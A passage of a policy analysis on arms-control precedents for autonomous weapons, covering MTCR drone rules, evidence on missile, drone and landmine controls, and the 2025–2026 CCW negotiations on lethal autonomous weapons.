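The drone is therefore in Category I, provided that its structure can carry the heavier load. To keep it out, the designer would have to reduce the combined weight of payload and fuel it can lift to below 560 kg, since a drone carrying 500 kg of payload needs 60 kg of fuel to fly 300 km. The regime measures range one way and ignores radio link limits, so a drone that normally turns back after 200 km can still exceed the threshold.

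The figures below are approximate and come from published specifications.

| Aircraft | Payload | One-way range | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk (US surveillance drone) | 1,360 kg | Over 20,000 km | I |
| Reaper (US armed drone) | 1,700 kg | 1,850 km | I |
| Wing Loong II (Chinese armed drone) | 480 kg | Well over 300 km | II, on the advertised payload |
| Bayraktar TB2 (Turkish armed drone) | 150 kg | Well over 300 km | II |
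| Shahed-136 (Iranian one-way attack drone) | 50 kg | Up to about 2,000 km | II |

The threshold treats the unarmed Global Hawk more strictly than the Shahed, which explodes on its target. This is defensible if the aim is to stop nuclear delivery, because a Shahed could not lift a 500 kg warhead. It makes little sense for conventional war, because ten Shaheds carry as much as one missile at the threshold, and an army can launch them at ten different buildings.

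SIPRI (2026) reports that better guidance and propulsion are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles. No binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones, and existing regimes only partly address their spread.

### How the United States changed its reading

By the 2010s the presumption of denial was keeping American companies out of a growing market. The United States had exported Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of the regime, but was far more reluctant to sell them to other countries. The Mitchell Institute (2020), an air power think tank, complained that the policy treated drones as if they were nuclear-capable missiles and that China was exploiting this to win customers.

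From 2017 the first Trump administration asked the other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to relax the rule for slower drones. Any change needed consensus, and the members did not adopt one. On 24 July 2020 the administration announced that it would, on its own, treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as if they were in Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* explains that this covered the Reaper and the Global Hawk. Cruise missiles stayed under the stricter rule.

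The Biden administration kept the policy. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, it issued guidance for more case-by-case review of missile-related exports (Wilson and Swope, *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, 2025). In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter jet exports. The missile regime has never covered aircraft with a pilot on board, even though an F-16 can carry several tonnes for well over 300 km.

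The U.S. reinterpretation of Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) rules opened the way for a sale of more than 100 Reaper-type drones to Saudi Arabia, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. An American official told Reuters that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

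Analysts disagree about whether this damages the regime. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for more radical reform and describes the targeted spread of American missiles and drones to partners as part of the solution. Schörnig, in *Preserve Past Achievements!*, warned against removing drones from the regime before a broader agreement could replace the old rule. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, worried in 2018 that if members could relax the rule for drones because armies now use them in ordinary wars, they could use the same argument for conventionally armed ballistic missiles.

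Van Diepen's argument is more worrying for anyone designing a control on AI, because a technical limit with no court to interpret it lasts only as long as the main suppliers want it to. The 2020 policy left the threshold in the text but changed its effect by adding a speed test that the other members had not accepted.

### Sellers below the threshold and outside the regime

China is not a member of the missile regime, though it agreed in 1992 to follow its guidelines. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, an article by three political scientists republished in Al Majalla, reports that China claims the drones it exports fall just below Category I. But the Congressional Research Service notes that outside experts and press reports name China as a Category I exporter. Without access to the aircraft, observers abroad cannot easily tell whether a drone with an advertised payload of 480 kg could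 carry 500 kg.

Turkey is a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but its TB2 drone is too light for the regime's presumption of denial to apply. Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) counts 22 states that acquired armed drones between 2013 and 2021. China supplied nine of the eleven that did so by 2018. Of the eleven that followed, three bought from China and six from Turkey.

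War has since changed the market again. According to SIPRI data reported in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026), the United States and Iran accounted for 86% of recent military drone exports. Iran is not a member of the regime, though its main customer, Russia, is.

China has also tightened some of its export rules. From 18 November 2026 exporters need a licence for some complete drones and for autopilots and engines specially designed for uncrewed aircraft, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reports that the government eased procedures for products now common in civilian life. An autopilot turns software commands into aircraft movements, so China now controls the kind of connection between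 software and machine that proposals for AI controls address. China set this rule for its own reasons and can change it without consulting other suppliers.

### Evidence from missile programmes

Horowitz (2017), writing before he worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, judged that the Missile Technology Control Regime had slowed the spread of long-range ballistic missiles but had struggled with cruise missiles. Like most of the evidence on the subject, this is an expert's judgement based on case histories. Researchers have only a few dozen missile programmes to compare, and they cannot observe how missiles would have spread in the 1990s without the regime.

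The record on missile programmes is partly encouraging. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned Condor II, a joint project for a missile with a range of up to about 1,000 km, and Brazil, South Africa and Taiwan stopped or cut back their programmes. India, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan continued theirs, and North Korea became a supplier to other countries.

These countries differed in how much they wanted missiles. Argentina had returned to civilian rule and needed American goodwill, while South Africa was ending its wars and apartheid. North Korea's leaders thought their survival depended on missiles. A government that was already losing interest would be easier to persuade but also more likely to quit on its own, so the number of cancelled programmes overstates what the controls achieved.

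Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose eight countries start missile programmes, the suppliers refuse to help any of them, and five give up. If three of the five would have run out of money or interest anyway, the regime stopped only two, though it appears to have stopped five. Observers can count the five, but must estimate the three from memoirs, budgets and guesses about what leaders would have done. It would be an even bigger mistake to conclude that the same controls would stop five out of eight determined governments, since the sample contains hardly any determined governments that the regime stopped.

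Delay needs a separate measure, because counting the states that have a weapon does not show how long others took to get it. In 1991 India arranged to buy rocket engines fuelled by liquid hydrogen, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet Union. The United States objected on missile control grounds, and in 1993 Russia agreed to supply finished engines without the technology. India did not successfully fly a rocket with its own engine of this kind until January 2014.

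India would have needed several years to build the engine even with Russian help, so the refusal may have delayed it by about a decade. The refusal probably did little for non-proliferation, because liquid hydrogen boils away and is therefore a poor fuel for a missile kept on standby. India tested a long-range solid-fuel missile in 2012 and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016.

A study that ended in 2005 could also have made the opposite error, recording India's engine as prevented when it was only delayed. A decade's delay can still be very valuable if a war ends, a government changes or defences improve in the meantime. It is worth much less if the buyer uses the time to build an industry that no foreign supplier can cut off.

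### Evidence from armed drones

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, assembled the first systematic dataset on which countries obtained military drones and tested possible explanations statistically. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and a state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would get the most sophisticated kinds. Supplier controls could therefore limit the spread of advanced drones somewhat, since a country that cannot build one has to find a seller.

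Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) later studied the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 in *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation*. They found that a country's type of government made no significant difference to whether it pursued or obtained armed drones until 2010. After that, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both. In their article republished by Al Majalla, they put the difference for 2011 to 2019 at more than eight to one.

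ThePrint's *China has become a major exporter of armed drones* links the change to China's entry into the market. Eighteen countries obtained armed drones in those years, and eleven of them bought from China. Nine of the eleven were not democracies when they first acquired the drones. On this account, American restraint did more to change who supplied and received the drones than to limit their number.

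The timing is consistent with American policy having caused the shift, but does not prove it. Chinese drones became available and affordable at about the same time as several wars in the Middle East raised demand. Some of China's customers might have bought from China anyway because it was cheaper or scrutinized buyers less. If the United States had sold freely, even more countries might have had armed drones by 2019. The study measures who obtained drones but does not estimate how many would have done so under a different American policy.

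*Proliferated Drones*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that American restrictions had "not significantly slowed drone proliferation", because buyers could buy from China or Israel instead.

However, counting the countries that own drones may miss a remaining benefit of refusing to export them. Drone Wars UK notes that Jordan's Chinese drones were not operational and that Jordan put them up for sale. The Lowy Institute pointed out that accurate strikes far from home also require satellite bandwidth, sensors, remote control stations and informants on the ground, which few countries can manage. If the best supplier refuses to sell, a country may still get a drone but lack much of what makes it useful. The benefit of refusing has shrunk as cheap one-way drones have become effective without most of that equipment.

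### Evidence from embargoes and the treaty

An embargo is easier to evaluate than a general export policy because it has a target and a date. Fourteen UN and 22 EU embargoes were in force during 2025. SIPRI found clear evidence of deliveries to embargoed destinations in Libya and Yemen, and of banned North Korean exports to Russia.

Such violations show that some weapons get through embargoes, but not how many would have arrived without an embargo. The political scientist Jennifer Erickson compared arms transfers between 1981 and 2004 and found that states which imposed embargoes, on average, reduced their exports to the targets. Her finding covers only those states' exports, and a target may still buy from other suppliers, usually at a higher price.

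In 2007 researchers at SIPRI and Uppsala University examined whether the targets of UN arms embargoes imposed since 1990 had changed their behaviour as the Security Council wanted. They found some improvement in about a quarter of the cases, and in nearly half when UN peacekeepers were present. Peacekeepers can watch airfields and borders, which would make an embargo harder to evade. But the UN tends to send them where the parties have accepted some kind of settlement, so part of the difference may come from the settlement.

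The Arms Trade Treaty presents the opposite problem from the embargoes, because its members choose to join. Many European states already had strict licensing laws when they ratified it. If members sold fewer weapons to abusive governments than non-members did, the gap might have existed before the treaty took effect in 2014. A convincing test would follow the same exporters before and after they joined and compare them with similar states that stayed out. Good evidence of the treaty's own effect is scarce because many annual reports are missing and some of the largest exporters have not joined.

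### Portable anti-aircraft missiles

The campaign against the spread of portable anti-aircraft missiles combined export controls with the removal of weapons already in circulation. One person can carry such a missile and fire it from the shoulder at a low-flying aircraft. By the US government's count, these missiles have hit more than 40 civilian aircraft since the 1970s and killed over 800 people.

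Governments helped create the danger from shoulder-fired missiles. In the 1980s the CIA supplied roughly 2,000 Stinger missiles to Afghans fighting the Soviet army, and later spent tens of millions of dollars trying to buy back the unused ones. In November 2002 attackers fired two Soviet-designed missiles at an Israeli airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, and narrowly missed.

In 2003 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on stricter guidelines for exporting shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. They should sell only to governments or government-authorised agents, and should check that the buyer can guard its stock. The buyer should store the missiles apart from their gripstocks, the reusable units that hold the trigger and electronics, so that a thief who breaks into only one store does not get a weapon that will fire normally. This controls the connection between the two parts, and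 it works because both are physical objects that soldiers can lock up and count.

The United States also paid other governments to secure or destroy surplus missiles. By 2011 it had helped destroy more than 32,500 of them in over 30 countries. Many came from ageing stockpiles in former communist states that had little military use for them and welcomed the money.

That was a large reduction, but it is weak evidence of how many attacks the campaign prevented. Most of the owners who agreed to destroy their missiles were governments that did not intend to fire them at airliners. The danger was that somebody would steal or sell the missiles, and nobody knows how likely that was. Attacks on civilian aircraft were also already rare, so a few years without one could be due to luck, better airport security or a change in terrorists' preferences.

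Losing control of one stockpile can quickly undo part of the work of limiting the spread of weapons, as happened in Libya. Muammar Gaddafi's government had acquired an estimated 20,000 portable missiles, and fighters looted its depots during the 2011 war. An international team found and disabled about 5,000 of the missiles within months. Air strikes had destroyed others, and some reached neighbouring countries.

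Even so, the counts alone understate the case for the programme. Nobody can fire a crushed missile or copy it over the internet, and a militia cannot easily build a replacement. The missiles that the teams never found also become less usable as their batteries and other parts deteriorate. The programme could therefore reduce the danger even if every determined buyer kept looking.

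## Banning a type of weapon, and the talks on autonomous weapons

Export licences limit who can buy a weapon but leave it legal. States sometimes go further and agree to give up a type of weapon themselves. People who want a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the bans on blinding lasers (1995), anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) as precedents.

### Three bans compared

The laser ban is part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Protocol IV forbids the use or transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Lasers built for other purposes, such as rangefinders, remain legal even if they blind someone by accident, so a laser's status depends largely on what its designers intended.

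The Mine Ban Treaty defines the mines it covers by what sets them off. It covers mines designed to explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", but not mines that a soldier sets off by remote control or mines designed to be set off by vehicles.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions uses numerical limits to define the weapons it bans. It prohibits weapons that scatter explosive submunitions of less than 20 kg each, because many of these fail to explode and later kill civilians. But it exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than 4 kg, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or disable itself. The states that adopted the treaty in 2008 therefore treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as one reason to allow it.

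| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Use and transfer | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer |
| Parties | 111 | About 160 | About 110 |
| Verification | None | Yearly reports; members can vote to send a fact-finding mission | Yearly reports; members can ask each other for explanations |
| Stockpiles destroyed | No duty to destroy | More than 55 million mines | About 1.5 million munitions, holding 179 million submunitions |

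No one has confirmed that an army has used a purpose-built blinding laser in war. That is a good result, but few armies had bought such lasers by 1995, so it is hard to say how much the protocol prevented.

The ban on mines has had larger but more mixed results. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaign groups, recorded more than 9,000 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war in 1999, roughly 3,500 in 2013 and 6,279 in 2024. Much of the recent increase comes from Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, and Syria, which had not joined during its civil war. The counts depend on how well each country records its injured, so they are better evidence of a long decline and partial reversal than of how many people the treaty saved.

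Members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, and no one has confirmed that any member has used the weapons since joining. However, none of the 17 countries that campaigners list as producers is a member. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

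In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined either treaty. Their governments said the threat from Russia had grown. Finland had finished destroying its stockpile of about a million mines a decade earlier.

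Withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect after six months, but a country that is in an armed conflict at that point remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine therefore announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and several members objected.

The five countries that withdrew are a small share of the treaty's more than 160 members, but their departure is worrying because they had unusually strong reasons to want mines. It suggests that a ban may not hold when members expect to need the weapon. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay, so the threat alone does not explain the withdrawals.

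### Why some bans succeed

All three treaties have a definition that an army's lawyers can apply without much argument. That helps members comply, but it doesn't make states join or stay. Several states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the mine ban treaty, although its definition of an anti-personnel mine hadn't changed since 1997.

Low military value better explains why countries agreed to ban some weapons. Blinding lasers offered armies little that bullets did not. A 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found that anti-personnel mines had rarely made a decisive difference in past wars, and many retired generals agreed. Most countries that still valued mines or cluster munitions did not join the treaties banning them, and the countries that left did so when they came to value mines more.

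Visible victims clearly mattered for mines and cluster munitions. Campaigners brought survivors to the negotiations, and diplomats could see what the weapons did. Laos is still clearing submunitions from the Vietnam War, when American aircraft dropped more than 270 million of them there. It hosted a meeting on cluster munitions in autumn 2026, according to Fruet's *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026). But a ban can succeed without victims, since the laser ban came before there were any.

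The choice of forum also affected the outcome, because the CCW decides by consensus, which in practice lets any member block a decision. In 1996 its members agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, so Canada and others started separate talks where decisions could pass by a two-thirds majority. The other negotiators refused to grant an exception for Korea, and the United States, which had asked for it, didn't sign. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, and the CCW's attempt to regulate them collapsed in 2011. The CCW did ban blinding lasers by consensus. China, Russia and the United States have all joined that protocol, but joining required them to give up little.

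Three cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially since all three are successes. An older ban, which failed, helps test them. In 1899 several powers agreed not to drop explosives from balloons and similar craft for five years. The definition was clear and the weapon was then nearly useless. By 1907, when states tried to renew the ban, aircraft were improving, and France, Germany and Russia did not sign. This suggests that low military value can produce a ban but can't preserve it if the technology improves.

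The comparison suggests that autonomous weapons will be hard to ban. Their military value is high and rising, partly because a drone that finds its own target can keep attacking after a jammer cuts its radio link. Their victims are also harder to recognise, since a wound looks the same whether a person or software chose the target.

### Thirteen years of talks

In 2013 the CCW's members agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all members, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war) applies to these weapons. In 2021 the members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

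Members gave the group a more specific task in 2023. They asked it to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument" but did not specify the kind of instrument, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Both supporters and opponents of new law could accept this wording because an instrument could be a binding treaty or a voluntary code. This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that members asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

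The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it after each session. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 countries supported that position. There was less progress elsewhere in the CCW. Its annual meeting in November 2025 had no general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

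On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus.

### Banning some systems and restricting others

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts how armies use the rest. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects a user can't sufficiently understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and a requirement for human supervision.

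Under the ICRC's proposal, an army could send a loitering munition to look for tanks in an empty desert for 20 minutes, provided it behaves predictably. Sending the same munition to look for soldiers would be illegal. If a soldier chose a particular tank and decided when to strike it, the rules on autonomous weapons would not apply.

The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people resembles the Mine Ban Treaty. An anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous weapon, since it goes off when a person steps on it, without any soldier deciding to attack that person.

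A government that dislikes new limits can also accept two tiers if the banned group is small enough. China has proposed a ban on "unacceptable" systems, but its description includes weapons that nobody can stop once they start and that learn to exceed what people expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a government would lose almost nothing by giving it up.

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons joined with other technology so that together they can find a target, choose it and attack it with no person intervening. The final version leaves out cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Armies should also take these measures:

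- operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- limit the scale of the operation, the kinds of target, the duration and the area;
- make it possible to stop or disable the weapons, where feasible; and
- guard against bias in data and models, and against operators who trust the machine too much.

Responsibility for using the weapons also stays with people and "cannot be transferred" to machines.

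On 1 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) praised the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations and urged states to adopt it or something stronger. Three days later, the group adopted a weaker text. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that the experts could not agree on what to prohibit or restrict and mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but is not in the final text.

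### Human control, human judgment and existing law

Campaigners and the ICRC want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its policy. The chair of the talks tried to combine the two phrases as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in a background paper listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

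The difference between control and judgment matters once a weapon is in the air. Suppose a commander studies a valley, decides that only enemy tanks are there, and sends a munition to search it for six hours. The commander has exercised judgment, but has no control if refugees enter the valley in the third hour while the radio link is down. A rule based on judgment might be satisfied when the commander gives the order, while a rule based on control might require a working link, or a search short enough for the original assessment to stay true.

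Strictly requiring autonomous drones to keep a working radio link would rule out much of what armies want from them, since armies are buying them partly to defeat jamming. Limits on how long and where a drone can operate are more practical, because a commander can set them before launch and they don't depend on a radio.

These terms are part of a wider dispute about whether states need new law. Humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm. According to Jurist, a legal news service, most governments at the November conference held that the drafters of those laws did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. The law also sets no numerical limit on how long a munition may search or how often it may be wrong, so two armies can set very different limits under the same rule. Opponents of a treaty can reply that this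 flexibility is useful, because a sensible limit in a desert would be reckless in a city.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what the experts should do next. They had three main proposals.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the fastest process. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes a newsletter on disarmament diplomacy and favours a treaty.

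Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed producing a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations a year. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

Supporters of a treaty had recently won a vote in a UN General Assembly committee. On 29 October, 163 countries voted to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained. In 2025, 156 countries supported a similar resolution.

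Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its own count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The CCW has 128 parties, so even by Jurist's description a large majority was willing to negotiate. Only about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline.

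According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), Russia was expected to object to the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. On the Monday of the conference, Russia blocked the agenda. Members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention was working.

The negotiations over the mandate took place behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed:

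| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions |
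| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text. The conference's final document names no country that objected, so these details come from people in and around the room.

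The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the other deletions. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. But that resolution named a convention as the goal, while the CCW mandate mentions a binding protocol only as a form that the experts may recommend and no longer refers to prohibitions. A state can therefore take part for two years without accepting that a binding protocol or prohibitions should result.

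### The mandate and the timetable to 2028

The final document, which the UN will issue as CCW/CONF.VII/11, calls for the experts to produce an instrument that specifies how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how to implement it. They must also consider whether states need to codify or develop that law. In their report, they will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol, according to 日本時事新聞.

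The experts will meet for ten days a year:

- **1–5 March 2027:** first session.
- **30 August–3 September 2027:** second session.
- **10–12 November 2027:** the chair reports on progress to the CCW's annual meeting.
- **2028:** ten more days of talks, then the final report to that year's annual meeting.

This totals 20 days of talks, compared with 30 under Schialer's proposal and 25 in a single year under the seven-country plan. The conference estimated that a year's sessions would cost $348,700, which is very little for talks meant to govern a whole class of weapons.

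The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". It is some progress from 2023, because the experts must now write an instrument rather than just a list of elements for one. ICRC (2026) regretted that members "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called it "an empty agreement".

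The critics have the stronger argument on their main concern. The experts work by consensus, so any one country can keep a recommendation for a protocol out of their report. If the recommendation stays in, one country can still block it at the annual meeting. Russia and the United States will be able to block it at either stage in 2028, and the mandate gives them no reason to change their positions.

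### The reasons of the sceptics

In its working paper of 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding document is easier to revise as technology and military practice change, and that governments could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

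The point about revision is serious, because states have rarely amended CCW protocols and a definition written in 2028 could be out of date by the time enough countries ratify it. But it is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against a ban on targeting people, which would not depend on how a particular model works. The American timetable also fits poorly with the claim about speed, since it allowed three years for a first version of a document that no country would have to ratify.

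The claim about civilian safety may well be true for some weapons. A munition that recognises an ambulance and turns away is safer for civilians than an unguided shell. Supporters of a two-tier approach can accept this, because they would let armies keep such weapons, subject to limits.

Russia contends that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, Russia argued in a 2024 working paper, which it cited again in November, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework. Consensus gives each state a veto, which it has an interest in keeping. Russia also uses drones on a large scale in Ukraine, and its government probably would not give up an advantage there for a treaty.

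Some sceptics worry more about who would join. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement. But it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones, and thought that countries with advanced technology had to take part. 日本時事新聞 defends this position by pointing out that a protocol without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. The Baltic states and Finland gave much the same reason for leaving the Mine Ban Treaty.

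### The reasons of treaty supporters

Many supporters of a ban believe it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. WZDM reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called machines with that power "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. States will now miss it. The moral argument supports a ban on targeting people, but it applies less to a munition that seeks out and attacks empty radar stations.

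The ICRC's November statement also gives a practical reason. There are signs that AI can act outside the control of its developers and users, and a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do can't judge whether an attack is lawful. This applies to attacks on objects as well as people. Better average accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because a weapon may perform well in tests and still fail badly in a new environment.

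At a New York forum in September, ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). States banned blinding lasers before armies had come to rely on them, and the record of the other bans suggests that autonomous weapons will become harder to give up with each year of use. Armies may already rely on drones that find vehicles by themselves. Weapons that seek out individual people are probably less established, so a ban on those has a better chance.

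### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. The mine and cluster munitions treaties are the obvious models. A group of willing countries could hold a conference, adopt a treaty by majority vote and open it to all countries. The treaty could include the prohibitions that were dropped from the CCW text at 3:30 in the morning.

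Such a treaty could affect countries that refuse to join. The United States never signed the Mine Ban Treaty, but it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991 and suspended exports of them in 1992. In November 2024, however, the Biden administration approved sending such mines to Ukraine. Treaty members could refuse to buy or sell banned weapons, which would shrink the market. Banks and pension funds might also avoid the manufacturers, as many did with makers of cluster munitions.

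The effect would probably be weaker for autonomous weapons. Mines cost a few dollars and mattered little to the richest armies, but those armies are now investing heavily in autonomy. A treaty might also divide military alliances if some members could use the weapons and others could not. The cluster munitions treaty deals with this by letting countries that have joined it fight alongside countries that have not, although the former may not request the use of cluster munitions when they control the choice of weapon.

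States negotiating outside the CCW would also have to decide how to check compliance. This is harder than for mines, which leave evidence in the ground, because a software update can change what a drone attacks.

### Action by the General Assembly

The General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block a decision. Its resolutions don't bind states, but it can call a conference to negotiate a binding treaty. In 2016 it voted to start negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons. The following year 122 countries adopted the treaty, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

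The 163 votes of October 2026 don't show that 163 countries would support a similar conference on autonomous weapons. The resolution addressed the CCW and called for an "instrument", which can be voluntary. A country could vote for it to please campaigners while counting on Russia or the United States to block the result. A vote to open treaty negotiations would show how many supporters are willing to go ahead without the main military powers.

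An Assembly process has an advantage over a conference that a few governments organise because all 193 UN members can take part. These include more than 60 countries that don't belong to the CCW, and armies may first use autonomous weapons in some of those countries.

### National policy

A government can restrict its own armed forces unilaterally. The best-known example is the American directive on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the United States also launched a voluntary declaration on the military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. Such policies can be detailed because they don't need the agreement of rivals. They can also change quickly. In June 2026, for example, the White House ordered an update to the directive.

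National policy has often made a treaty easier to reach. In September 1995, the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, about six weeks before the CCW adopted its protocol on them. Belgium outlawed anti-personnel mines in 1995, two years before most other countries agreed to. Countries that want to ban autonomous weapons that target people could pass national laws now, covering purchases and exports as well as use. Those laws would not restrain Russia or the United States, but they would show which governments are themselves willing to give up the weapons.

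## Whether weapons controls can reach software and commercial parts

Like a treaty or an export licence, a national ban on buying autonomous weapons works only if officials can identify and find the objects it covers. They could do this with mines and portable missiles. But in an autonomous drone, the part that chooses the target is a software file, and hobbyists can buy most of the hardware around it.

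### What conventional controls rely on

Destroying portable missiles reduces their supply, but deleting a copy of a model's weights does not have the same effect. Nobody can prove that the owner kept no other copy, and making a new one takes minutes.

Export controls work best when few companies can make an item. So far, few companies can make the largest AI models, but many groups can train a small model for one military task. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Training such a model takes labelled pictures and modest computing power.

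Inspectors also look for visible differences between legal and illegal versions of an item. For example, they can open a cluster munition and count and weigh its submunitions. But they can't distinguish software that tracks tractors from software that tracks tanks without running it.

India's long wait for its own rocket engine showed that slow production gives suppliers time. Software also takes time to develop. AI drones need new algorithms, a lot of data and computing power, and long testing in different environments, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. But most of that delay comes before the first working version. An army can then copy the software to ten thousand drones in days, whereas a factory has to build every missile.

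A seller of fighter jets keeps power over the buyer because the jets need spare parts. A buyer that holds an AI model's weights does not depend on the seller in this way, because weights do not wear out. Tracking software may lose accuracy when the enemy changes its camouflage, but the buyer's army can retrain it on its own footage. The seller keeps similar power only if the model stays on the seller's servers.

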